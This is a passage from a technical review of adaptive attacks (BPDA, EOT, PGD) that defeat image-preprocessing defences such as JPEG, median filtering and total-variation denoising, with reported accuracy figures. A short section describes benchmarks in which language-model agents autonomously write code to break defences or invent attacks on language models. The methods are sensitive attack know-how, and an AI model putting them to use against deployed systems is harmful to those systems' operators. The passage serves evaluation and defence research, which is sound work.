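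### Median filtering: follow the pixel that supplied the median

As Guo and colleagues predicted, an attacker can pass gradients through the median filter without any special technique. In the 3 by 3 window from the earlier example, with values of 98 to 103 around a central 255, the output of 101 comes from the top right pixel, so that pixel receives the whole gradient for that output. Every pixel belongs to nine windows, and its total gradient is the sum over the windows in which it supplied the median. The central pixel probably supplies none of the medians and so gets no gradient.

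This gradient is exact, but only for small changes. If the attacker raises the top right pixel from 101 to 105, the median rises only to 102, because a different pixel is now the median. A single large step therefore achieves less than the gradient predicts, and FGSM leaves all pixels with a zero gradient unchanged. PGD works better because it recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it can raise one pixel after another until the values across the whole window have shifted.

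### JPEG: a smooth model of the rounding

Most of JPEG is also easy to differentiate, because colour conversion, chroma subsampling and the discrete cosine transform (DCT) are weighted sums with constant derivatives.

Keeping only an image's largest DCT coefficients, without rounding them to multiples of a step size, gives little protection by itself. Tramèr and colleagues broke a defence that compressed images this way. Its designers had claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST against attackers who could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code was already differentiable, and ran the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on the filter and network together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 that Carlini and Wagner had reported for an undefended network.

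The rounding is the real obstacle. Shin and Song replaced it with a differentiable approximation. If $u$ is a coefficient divided by its step size, one function that would serve is

$$r(u) = \text{round}(u) + \big(u - \text{round}(u)\big)^3.$$

For a coefficient of 42 and a step size of 10, $u$ is 4.2 and $r(u)$ is 4.008, close to the true value of 4. But the slope is now $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$ instead of zero, and it rises to 0.75 as $u$ approaches 4.5. The slope is still zero when a coefficient is an exact multiple of its step size, which is common in photographs already compressed with JPEG at the same quality. The random start in PGD moves the coefficients off these exact multiples.

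The attacker must either know the JPEG quality setting, which determines the quantization step sizes, or optimize for several settings at once, as Shin and Song did.

### BPDA: the real filter forwards, a stand-in backwards

Athalye and colleagues introduced a more general technique, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real filter when computing the output, but uses the slope of a differentiable stand-in when computing the gradient. For a filter that returns something close to its input, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. The Jacobian then drops out of the formula:

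$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

In practice, the attacker filters the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image and applies the resulting step to the unfiltered one. This takes one extra line of code in an ordinary PGD attack.

For example, a filter might round a single number to the nearest ten and pass it to a classifier whose loss rises by 0.3 for each unit of the filter's output. For an input of 42, the output is 40, and the true slope is zero because 41 and 43 also give 40. If the attacker uses the identity as a stand-in for the filter when computing the slope, the result is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so the attacker increases the input. With steps of 2, the first step reaches 44 and leaves the output at 40. The second reaches 46, where the output jumps to 50 and the loss rises by 3. An attacker who could change the input by at most 2 would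 stop at 44, with no increase in the loss.

The example also shows why the forward pass should use the real filter. An attacker who replaced the rounding with the stand-in in both passes would compute a gain of 0.6 at 44, where the real gain is zero. Athalye and colleagues found that doing this was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another. BPDA usually takes more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is approximate.

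An attacker can also use stand-ins other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues used the ramp $\min(\max(x - k/10, 0), 1)$ as the stand-in for the $k$-th digit. Rounding the ramp up gives the encoding, although they write that rounding it down does.

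### When the identity is a good stand-in

Athalye and colleagues justify using the identity as a stand-in for the filter $g$ by the condition $g(x) \approx x$. For rounding, averaging gives a more exact justification. If a random number between −5 and 5 is added to 42, the sum falls evenly between 37 and 47. Rounding it to the nearest ten gives 40 in 80% of cases and 50 in 20%, for an average of 42. The same holds for any starting value, so averaging the rounding function over the width of one step gives the identity exactly. An image contains thousands of coefficients at different positions within their steps, so the errors of the stand-in partly cancel.

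Treating JPEG as the identity function is less accurate for the finest patterns. At quality 50, JPEG rounds the highest-frequency luminance coefficient to zero until its magnitude passes 49.5, whereas the identity preserves every small change. The attack therefore uses part of its perturbation budget on patterns that the compression erases. It can still succeed through the lower frequencies, where the quantization steps are small, but an attacker who uses the quantization table to ignore coefficients that the attack can't change enough to survive rounding should do better.

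The identity is a poor approximation of a filter that moves pixels. If the defender flips the image from left to right, the identity assigns the gradient for the left edge to the right edge. The attacker can avoid this error by differentiating through the flip.

Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, tried to defeat BPDA by making $g(x)$ very different from $x$. Their defence runs an attack on a second network and changes pixel values by up to 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. Each step of that attack contains operations without a useful derivative, so the adversary must approximate all of them, and the errors build up. In their tests, BPDA found adversarial images when the defence used one or two steps, but hardly any when it used more than four. These results do not rule out a better attack.

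This approach is hard to apply to JPEG compression, median filtering or total-variation denoising, because their output must stay close to the original image for an ordinary classifier to recognise it. That closeness also lets an attacker substitute the identity function for the filter when computing gradients.

### Total variation with random dropout: BPDA and EOT

Ordinary total-variation denoising has a usable derivative, but approximating the filter by the identity is easier to implement. In the earlier example of three pixels merged into one flat area, raising one pixel by 3 raises all three outputs by 1, whereas the identity wrongly gives a rise of 3 in one output. If the attacker raises all three pixels by 3, the identity is correct. The approximation is therefore most accurate for smooth perturbations, which are the ones the filter preserves.

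Because of the random dropout in the version by Guo and colleagues, the attacker also needs a perturbation that works on average. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) maximizes the average loss over the random draws $r$. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker estimates from $n$ draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(g_r(x)),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(g_{r_i}(x)),y).$$

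Suppose the derivative for one pixel is +3 in 60% of draws and −2 in the other 40%. The average is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel's value, but a single draw gives the wrong sign 40% of the time. The average of ten draws has the wrong sign only about 5% of the time and is exactly zero another 11% of the time.

Since each gradient also has to pass through the reconstruction, Athalye and colleagues combine EOT with BPDA:

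1. Draw $n$ random patterns of discarded values and reconstruct the image for each.
2. Compute the classifier's gradient at each reconstruction, and treat it as the gradient at the original image.
3. Average the $n$ gradients and take one step within the budget.
4. Repeat with new random patterns.

Step 4 uses new patterns because an attack that reuses a small fixed set can overfit to that set, as Athalye and colleagues found with another randomized filter. In their attack on a network with random internal dropout, ten draws per step were enough.

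The attack takes a moderate amount of computation. Das and colleagues measured roughly 50 milliseconds per image for ordinary total-variation denoising. At that speed, 1,000 steps with ten draws each would take a little over eight minutes, plus the time for the network itself. Athalye and colleagues argue that extra computing time should not count as security, so a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

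If the filter causes vanishing or exploding gradients, the attacker can change variables. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only images that the filter $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker can then leave the filter out of the calculation. None of the three standard filters requires this, although JPEG has many such images, because compressing a picture a second time at the same quality changes it very little.

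### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an evaluation has failed because of masked gradients. All of them apply to attacks on the complete defence:

- One-step attacks do better than repeated ones. A repeated attack has more freedom to find a high loss, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than attacks with full access. An attacker with full access can do everything a black-box attacker can. An adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under its designers' own full-access attack, but only 67% against images computed on a different network. BPDA reduced it to 30%.
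- Attacks without a budget do not always succeed. An attacker who may change every pixel completely can replace the picture with one of another class, so accuracy should fall to zero.
- Random search finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none. If 100,000 or so random points within the budget include a success, a gradient attack should have found one as well.
- A larger budget does not increase success. Every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, and many more are.

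The first sign, a one-step attack beating an iterative one, is easy to misread when the defence is a filter. In the SHIELD experiments, FGSM lowered accuracy more than I-FGSM with every filter, but the attackers did not differentiate through the filter, so the result is not evidence for or against gradient masking.

The third sign revealed a flaw in a defence that combines several networks through error-correcting codes. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. They took the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a numerically unstable series of logarithms. After removing it and strengthening the attack, they reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

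Random search can also succeed because a randomized classifier sometimes misclassifies unaltered images. Tramèr and colleagues lowered the accuracy of one randomized MNIST classifier below 50% with a few thousand random perturbations. They then noticed that it misclassified unaltered digits in 5% to 10% of runs, so an attacker could submit the same image until the classifier got it wrong. Any filter with random dropout needs to be tested repeatedly on unaltered images to check for this.

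Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not catch every case. A defence that shows none of the signs may still mask gradients.

### What counts as an adaptive evaluation

Under one definition, an attack is adaptive only if someone constructs it after the defence is final. If the defender then changes the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive. Running BPDA because it broke an earlier filter is therefore not enough if the new filter works differently.

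According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they selected from three leading conferences without needing new techniques, although most of these defences had already been tested with adaptive attacks. The original evaluations had often reused an attack built for another defence, stopped after too few steps or maximized a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded.

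For a filter, their advice leads to roughly this procedure:

1. Attack the filter and classifier together, starting with the simplest method that could work.
2. Check that a higher value of the loss really means a more successful attack.
3. Increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, and restart from several random points.
4. Add attacks of a different type, including ones that query the system without using gradients.
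5. Count an image as correctly classified only if it survives every attack.

Transferred images are a weak replacement for step 4. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of less than about 50% accuracy under attack. Transfer works well when the substitute model is nearly identical to the target, and BPDA can be seen as a transfer attack of this kind.

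An attacker also needs a different objective to evade a detector. One of the thirteen defences adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change too much, which resembles feature squeezing with noise in place of a filter. The detector caught both Carlini-Wagner images, which lie so close to the decision boundary that noise changes their label, and PGD images, which the classifier labels with abnormally high confidence. Adding EOT to PGD was not enough to evade it. Tramèr and colleagues instead perturbed each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, and applied EOT to that objective. This reduced the detection rate from the reported 71.4% to zero.

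Defences are still published with incomplete adaptive tests. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) examined a defence that alters the scores it returns, not the images, to steer query-based attacks in the wrong direction. Its designers had already revised it once to resist adaptive attacks. Fu and colleagues' attack switched between lowering and raising the reported loss whenever it stopped making progress, and accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

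### How much work adaptation takes

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests that claim directly by measuring how many image defences language-model agents can break when they write and run code by themselves. The best combination of agents broke 87% of defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 37% of those in the original research code. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%.

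In an earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the test contains 24 exercises and 51 research defences, including feature squeezing and a defence based on JPEG. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half its original value. It first has to run the defence correctly, then make it differentiable, then attack it with FGSM and finally with an iterative attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 research defences, respectively.

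The agent usually failed to make a defence differentiable because some component had no obvious smooth replacement. In one case, it wrote a custom gradient that only added up the pixel values, which was nonzero but useless. It also never found a fix for obfuscated gradients. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

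These attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. The success rates come from 2025 models and are probably too low for current ones. They also apply more to unfamiliar research code than to ordinary filters, because an attacker facing plain JPEG compression can run it with a standard library and already knows a suitable stand-in.

Newer agents also tune known attacks and develop new ones. Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, use language models to tune the Carlini-Wagner attack for each image and blend it with two others. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed, tested and revised attack algorithms without human help, producing attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Claudini's attacks target language models, so they are only indirect evidence about image filters. For image defences, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes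 that the best way to build a strong adaptive attack had usually been for a person to write and run code.

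## What is left of each filter when the attacker adapts

An attacker who takes the filter into account removes almost all of the accuracy that JPEG compression and total-variation denoising keep against an unaware attacker. In three sets of tests on ImageNet classifiers, accuracy fell to between 0% and 5%. The evidence suggests the same for median filtering, but most of it comes from other kinds of system.

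### From over 60% to zero

Athalye and colleagues attacked the five filters from Guo and colleagues' study, including JPEG and total-variation minimization with random pixel dropout. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and Inception v3, which labels 78.0% of unaltered images correctly. When the attacker was unaware of the filters and altered the images by a normalized L2 dissimilarity of 0.01, the best filters kept accuracy above 60%, as Guo and colleagues had found with a ResNet-50.

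Athalye and colleagues then included the filter in the attack. For JPEG, they used BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in, and for total variation, they combined BPDA with EOT. They picked a random wrong class for each image and ran the search for 100 to 10,000 steps. At the same dissimilarity of 0.01, every image received the chosen wrong label, even with the strongest of the five filters, so accuracy was 0%. They do not give separate figures for each filter, but they state that an attacker can bypass each one independently.

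This test is hard for the attacker because the attack was targeted and 0.01 was the smallest dissimilarity Guo's group had considered. For a picture whose pixel values have a root-mean-square of 0.5, a dissimilarity of 0.01 means a typical change of 0.005, or 1.3 out of 255.

Such a small perturbation can survive JPEG compression if the attacker concentrates it in a few coefficients. Changing the luminance of every pixel by 1.3 with random signs typically changes each coefficient by 1.3. At quality 75, the smallest luminance step is 5, so a change of this size cannot move a coefficient away from zero. But the perturbation has a total L2 length of about 10 over an 8 by 8 block, and an attacker who knows about the compression can use the same length to change four low-frequency coefficients by 5 each. The step sizes for these coefficients are mostly between 5 and 8, so the changes often survive.

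### Two later tests of JPEG and total variation

Zhang and Gao (*Countering Adversarial Examples*, 2021) tested JPEG at quality 75 and Guo et al.'s total-variation method against attackers who were aware of the filter and attackers who were not. The unaware attacker used I-FGSM against a ResNet-v2 50, with a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. Accuracy was 9.5% without a filter, 50.0% with JPEG and 48.8% with total variation. Under FGSM with the same budget, accuracy was 29.4% with JPEG and 33.7% with total variation.

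For the adaptive attack, Zhang and Gao switched to Inception-v4 and ran 1,000 steps of BPDA. Accuracy on unaltered images was 74% with either filter, but under attack it fell to 1% with JPEG and 0% with total variation. Zhang and Gao do not state a perturbation budget for this test, so the result is weaker evidence than Athalye and colleagues'.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, set a limit but used fewer images, 100 from ImageNet that Inception v3 labelled correctly. They gave each image a random target class. After 50 rounds of BPDA, accuracy was below 5% with JPEG and with total variation, and more than 90% of the images were classified as their target class.

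These figures come from only 100 images, so if four remain correctly classified, a 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy extends to about 10%. The attack was also allowed larger perturbations. Qiu and colleagues, citing Athalye and colleagues, set the L2 limit at 0.05 per pixel value. This permits a typical change of about 13 out of 255, although the attack could stop earlier if it reached the target class. If the 0.05 in Athalye and colleagues' text is a misprint for 0.005, Qiu and colleagues' limit was ten times the one in the original attack.

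They also list 0% for both filters in a broader comparison of defences. That comparison combines their experiments with results from the literature, so these zeros may not be independent of the earlier ones. They also mark both filters as using adversarial training, but Athalye and colleagues measured 0% without it.

### SHIELD

SHIELD, which picks one of four JPEG qualities at random for each block, kept 59.3% accuracy against an FGSM attacker who didn't know about the defence and had a budget of 4. In the 50-round test by Qiu and colleagues, its accuracy fell below 5%, as did that of the ordinary filters, and the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the images.

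The random qualities give limited protection because the attacker does not need to predict them. The compressed block remains similar to the original at all four qualities, so the identity function is a reasonable approximation of the compression. Qiu and colleagues measured a root-mean-square difference of 0.04 between the original images and SHIELD's output, or about 10 out of 255. A perturbation large enough at low frequencies to survive quality 20 will often survive the higher qualities too.

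This test probably covered only part of SHIELD. Qiu and colleagues restricted it to defences that leave the classifier unchanged, but the full version has four retrained networks that vote on the label. An attacker with all four sets of weights could average the networks' gradients, but the test does not show how well that would work. It is also unclear whether Qiu and colleagues' implementation chose the JPEG qualities at random, because they describe SHIELD as random in one place but do not list randomness among its properties in another.

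### Median filtering

He, Wei and colleagues examined feature squeezing, the detection method that includes a median filter, in a 2017 study of combined defences. Athalye and colleagues cite that study as evidence that a combination is usually not much stronger than its strongest component.

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, September 2026) tests the median filter by itself. It studies systems in which a small network on a device answers when it is confident and otherwise sends the image to a larger network in the cloud. The attacker tries to make the small network unsure, so that too many images go to the cloud and other users have to wait.

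The experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The device kept an image only if the probability of the most likely class was at least 0.72 higher than that of the second. Without an attack, it sent 46.3% of 1,000 test images to the cloud. With 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255, the attacker raised this to 99.9%.

Gu and colleagues then tried twelve filter settings, including JPEG at qualities 90, 75 and 50, a 3 by 3 median filter, and the median filter combined with reduced colour depth. JPEG at quality 50 gave the best protection against an unaware attacker, but the device still sent 85.6% of the images to the cloud. When the attacker included the filter in the attack, the share was at least 99.8% with every setting. For the median filter, they used the identity as the stand-in, so the attack did not need the filter's exact gradient.

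The filters had a disadvantage in this test because filtering can itself make the network less confident. On unaltered images, the strongest settings lowered the small network's accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share of images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points. A filter can therefore remove some of the perturbation and still help the attacker.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared unaware and adaptive attackers in *ARB4WM*, a June 2026 benchmark for agents that control simulated robots from camera images. These agents use a world model, a learned model of how their surroundings change. The benchmark measures how much of the performance lost to an attack a filter restores:

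$$\text{recovery} = \frac{R_{\text{filtered}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attacked}}},$$

where $R$ is the agent's score on the task. Suppose an agent scores 900 normally, 300 under attack and 600 under the same attack with a filter. The recovery is 300/600 = 0.5. If an adaptive attack lowers the filtered score to 360, the recovery is 0.1. The difference of 0.4 is the adaptive gap, the part of the benefit that depended on the attacker's ignorance.

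On average over eight tasks, JPEG and median filtering had the highest recovery against unaware attackers. They also had larger adaptive gaps than added random noise. Noise recovered little to begin with and sometimes made performance worse, so its smaller gap is not a sign of strength. The filters helped least on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that filtering blurs the thin pole, the kind of detail that a median filter can erase.

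Recovery under adaptive attacks is reported as limited, so it may not be zero. But the averages include one-step attacks, and the iterative attacks ran for only ten steps, so an attack with more steps might reduce the recovery further.

In the two 2026 studies, Gu and colleagues measure where the system processes an image, and Zhang and colleagues measure how well an agent performs a task. Neither study attacks an ordinary classifier alone, so neither result can be converted into a robust accuracy for the median filter on ImageNet. The best reason to expect a low accuracy is still that an attacker can compute the filter's gradient exactly.

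### The results side by side

The table gives the available accuracy figures. Only the first row uses the same network and dissimilarity for both attackers. FGSM and I-FGSM had a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

| Filter | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker | Source and differences in setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest filters of Guo's group | Over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues, Inception v3, dissimilarity 0.01 |
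| JPEG, quality 75 | 50.0% | 1% | Zhang and Gao, I-FGSM on ResNet-v2 50, then BPDA on Inception-v4 with no stated budget |
| Total variation with dropout | 48.8% | 0% | Zhang and Gao, same setup as for JPEG |
| JPEG | Not tested | Under 5% | Qiu and colleagues, Inception v3, 100 images, L2 limit 0.05 |
| Total variation with dropout | Not tested | Under 5% | Qiu and colleagues, same setup as for JPEG |
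| SHIELD | 59.3% | Under 5% | FGSM test by Das and colleagues with retrained networks, then Qiu and colleagues, probably without them |
| Median, 3 by 3 | 51.1% | No accuracy figure | FGSM test by Das and colleagues. In the test by Gu and colleagues, the adaptive attack sent at least 99.8% of images to the cloud |

### Did randomness and a missing gradient help?

Tests do not support Guo and colleagues' prediction that total-variation minimization, being random and difficult to differentiate, would withstand an informed attacker better than fixed filters such as JPEG. Zhang and Gao measured 0% for total variation and 1% for JPEG, and Qiu and colleagues measured less than 5% for both.

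The attacker did not need to differentiate the filter, because the identity function was a close enough approximation. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, total-variation denoising changed an image by a root-mean-square of 0.034, slightly less than SHIELD did.

Random dropout was also a smaller obstacle than Guo's group expected. Athalye and colleagues added EOT to their attack, but Qiu and colleagues broke the filter with BPDA alone, and Zhang and Gao also describe their attack only as BPDA. BPDA alone is probably enough because the filter draws a new pattern at every step, so the errors in the individual gradients partly cancel over 50 or 1,000 steps, much as they would with averaging.

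Guo and colleagues may well be right that a median filter is weak. It is easy to differentiate, but that does not set it apart, because filters that are hard to differentiate also failed.

The attacks in these results succeed on nearly every image, so their success rates can't be used to tell whether total variation is harder to defeat than JPEG. The random version of total variation does at least take more computing time to attack.

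Image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from clean patches, could depend more on secrecy than on randomness. According to a personal communication from Guo's group that Athalye and colleagues cite, the defence may be stronger if the attacker does not know the exact quilting process.

### Adversarial training as a yardstick

The low figures for filters do not mean that every defence fails against an informed attacker. Adversarial training changes the network's weights instead of filtering its input. At each training step, the defender attacks the current network with PGD and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The aim is to solve

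$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training images. The inner part is the attacker's problem, and the outer part is the defender's. Because the defender recomputes the perturbations as the weights change, the network cannot succeed by learning to recognise one fixed set of altered images.

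In a 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues attacked several defences on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, or 8/255. The adversarially trained network from Mądry's group kept 47% accuracy, while four other defences kept between 0% and 9%. The researchers could not disprove the claims for adversarial training and found no sign that it relied on obfuscated gradients.

Results on ImageNet are a closer comparison for the filters. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training was difficult at that scale, but faster methods followed, including two that Zhang and Gao list, Fast and Free. Both kept about 43% accuracy under PGD with ten restarts and a budget of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. With a budget of 4, they kept 30% and 31%. These attacks had full access to the network, and a budget of 4 permits an L2 perturbation about three times as large as the 0.005 that Athalye and colleagues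 used to reduce accuracy with the filters to zero.

Adversarial training has considerable drawbacks. The networks trained for a budget of 4 labelled 55% and 60% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 74% for Inception-v4 with JPEG or total variation, though part of that difference comes from the choice of network. Training took about 12 hours with Fast and 52 with Free, whereas a JPEG filter needs no training. Athalye and colleagues also warn that training only on L-infinity perturbations gives limited protection against perturbations measured in other ways.

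Adversarially trained networks have improved on the 47% from 2018, and RobustBench ranks the newer ones.

### How much larger must the perturbation be?

A filter may increase the smallest perturbation that works even when robust accuracy at one budget is 0%. Suppose an attack needs an L2 distance of 0.5 without a filter and 1.5 with one. Accuracy at a budget of 2 is 0% in both cases, so testing only at that budget would not reveal the threefold increase.

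The published budgets leave room for an increase of this kind. For an Inception v3 image, the limit of 0.005 per pixel value corresponds to an L2 distance of about 2.6. Carlini and Wagner needed an average of 0.32, about an eighth of that limit, to reach the easiest wrong class on the undefended network. Athalye and colleagues used random target classes, which would have required larger changes, so the true margin is smaller, but a useful effect could still go undetected within it.

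The margin is clearer in the test by Gu and colleagues. Without a filter, their attack sent at least 99.9% of images to the cloud with a perturbation budget of only 0.5/255. They tested the filters at 8/255, sixteen times that budget, so a filter could have forced the attacker to use ten times the original perturbation and still appeared useless.

To measure a filter's effect, a researcher could plot accuracy against the maximum allowed perturbation, with and without the filter, using an adaptive attack on the filtered system, or compare the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Even a threefold increase in that smallest perturbation would have limited practical value if it were still too faint to notice, but would matter more if the attacker had to make visible changes.

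The tests also cover only some filter settings. Zhang and Gao used JPEG at quality 75, and Gu and colleagues went no lower than 50, but JPEG did best at quality 20 against FGSM attackers unaware of the filter. Stronger compression removes more of the low-frequency perturbation, so it might force an adaptive attacker to use a larger perturbation. In *DRIFT*'s robot experiments, the adaptive attack on JPEG at quality 50 still failed more than half the time, which suggests that adapting does not always make an attack fully effective again. All the total-variation results come from the version with random dropout, and ordinary total-variation denoising should be easier to attack.

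## Random, combined and learned preprocessing

Fixed filters fail because an informed attacker can find a perturbation that survives them. Defenders have tried to prevent this by choosing the filter at random, combining several filters, and training neural networks to restore clean images. Most of these defences have lost much of their claimed accuracy under stronger attacks. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, is the exception because it has a mathematical proof of robustness to small perturbations.

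### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues presented a simple randomized defence at ICLR 2018. It rescales a 299 by 299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a black 331 by 331 frame. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position.

Xie and colleagues' strongest attack optimized each perturbation for a small, fixed set of these combinations. Of the images Inception v3 had labelled correctly before the attack, it still labelled 32.8% correctly. They considered an attack over many more combinations computationally impossible.

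Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack with EOT, which needs only a small random sample of the 12,528 combinations at each step. With a perturbation budget of 0.031, the attack reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an image as misclassified only if it received a wrong label in all ten runs.

The combinations are also fairly similar, despite their number. None enlarges the image by more than about 10%, so a perturbation that works for one needs little adjustment to work for the others.

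### Why stronger randomness has a price

BaRT, a 2019 defence by Raff and colleagues, applies a random series of stronger transformations, including blurs, noise and colour shifts. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) tested it on four ImageNet networks. With five transformations, its accuracy was 5% to 11% under PGD with BPDA and EOT at a budget of 4/255. The attack used only five random draws per step, which is few for such varied transformations, so a more thorough attack might lower accuracy further.

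BaRT also lowers accuracy on clean images. With five transformations, a ResNet-v2 labelled only 50.8% of them correctly. With ten, this fell to 38.1%, while accuracy against a PGD attacker unaware of the defence rose only from 23.3% to 24.3%.

Gao and colleagues described the underlying dilemma in 2022: randomness strong enough to disrupt an attack also disrupts the classifier. Suppose a classifier is right whenever a certain score is positive. An image has a score of 2, and an attack lowers it to −1. A random filter then adds normally distributed noise to the score:

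| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean image classified correctly | Attacked image classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Over 99.9% | 2% |
| 3 | 75% | 37% |

The defender can recover the lost clean accuracy by training the classifier on randomly filtered images. But this training makes the network give nearly the same score for every random draw, so the standard deviation shrinks and the defence becomes less protective.

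Averaging the score over many draws has a similar effect. The noise cancels out, so the clean image's score returns to 2 and the attacked image's to −1. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that researchers should test this average, with enough draws to estimate it accurately, before they declare an attack successful. Otherwise, they may mistake a lucky draw for a robust defence or a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adding randomness rarely helps a defence unless the randomness has a principled role.

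### Stacking filters

Applying two filters in a row protects against an attacker who knows about them only if few perturbations survive both. JPEG compression, median filtering and total-variation denoising all preserve smooth changes, so a smooth perturbation can survive any combination of them.

For example, an attacker could raise the brightness of some 8 by 8 blocks by 4 out of 255 and lower that of others. JPEG at quality 50 keeps these changes in full. A 3 by 3 median filter alters them only near the corners of blocks, and mild total-variation denoising mainly softens the differences between blocks. A 224 by 224 image has 784 blocks, so even with all three filters in place the attacker can still choose 784 brightness values, though this does not prove that such a pattern would fool a given network.

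Stacking filters does not stop BPDA either. If each filter returns something close to its input, the whole chain usually does too, so the attack can still use the identity function to approximate it. SHIELD's mix of four JPEG qualities and the combinations that He and colleagues studied also added little protection. Each additional filter also removes some detail from clean images.

### DRIFT: filters trained to have different gradients

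Guesmi and Shafique's defence, DRIFT, places one of four small filters, chosen at random, in front of an unchanged classifier. Each filter has two convolutional layers and adds their output to the image. The defence is unrelated to the robot study of the same name.

Training adjusts the filters so that clean images keep their labels and perturbations computed on the bare classifier fail. It also tries to make the gradients through different filters unrelated, so that an attack on one filter will not transfer to another. For two filters with gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$, the similarity to be reduced is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

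$$\Gamma_{ij} = \left(\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|_2\,\|g_j\|_2}\right)^2.$$

Guesmi and Shafique report that a ResNet-v2 defended with DRIFT had 60.2% accuracy under PGD with BPDA and EOT at a budget of 4/255, compared with 6% for BaRT and 0% for JPEG. Without the terms that separate the gradients, DRIFT's accuracy under adaptive PGD was 3.7%. The separation hinders these attacks, but there are several reasons to doubt that it removes the adversarial examples.

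The 60.2% was measured under BPDA, which is weaker here because DRIFT's filters are differentiable and BPDA replaces their correct gradient with an approximate one. In the same paper, attacks using the true gradient and EOT reduced accuracy to 53.8% with PGD and 50.1% with AutoAttack.

These attacks also used only five random draws per step, which include all four filters only 23% of the time. On another network, ViT-B/16, increasing the draws from 5 to 10 lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 44.4%, and 20 draws lowered it to 38.6%. Because there are only four filters, an attacker could average the gradients through all of them exactly instead of sampling.

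A single perturbation can attack all four filters even when their gradients are unrelated. If the gradients have equal length and are at right angles to one another, then to a linear approximation, an L2 step along their sum raises each filter's loss half as much as a step of the same length aimed at that filter alone. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation twice as large to have the same effect on every filter. If two gradients were opposite, a step that raised one filter's loss would lower the other's, but the squared cosine penalizes opposite gradients as heavily as identical ones. The theoretical bound in *DRIFT* covers only perturbations computed on a single filter.

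Guesmi and Shafique checked for gradient masking by comparing the computed slope of the loss with a measured one in random directions. They regard the typical mismatch of 0.005 to 0.008 as small. But the gradient had a median length of 1.67 across 150,528 pixel values, so its slope in a random direction is typically only 1.67/√150,528, or about 0.004, which is smaller than the mismatch.

Some of the comparisons are also uncertain. Nearly all the ResNet-v2 accuracies for JPEG and BaRT are multiples of 1/189, which suggests a test set of only 189 images. Clean accuracy with JPEG at quality 50 was 45.0%, whereas Das and colleagues measured 71.5% on the same type of network with stronger compression. All the figures for DRIFT come from its designers, so the 60% is better treated as the result of one particular attack than as an established robust accuracy.

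### Filters that learn what images look like

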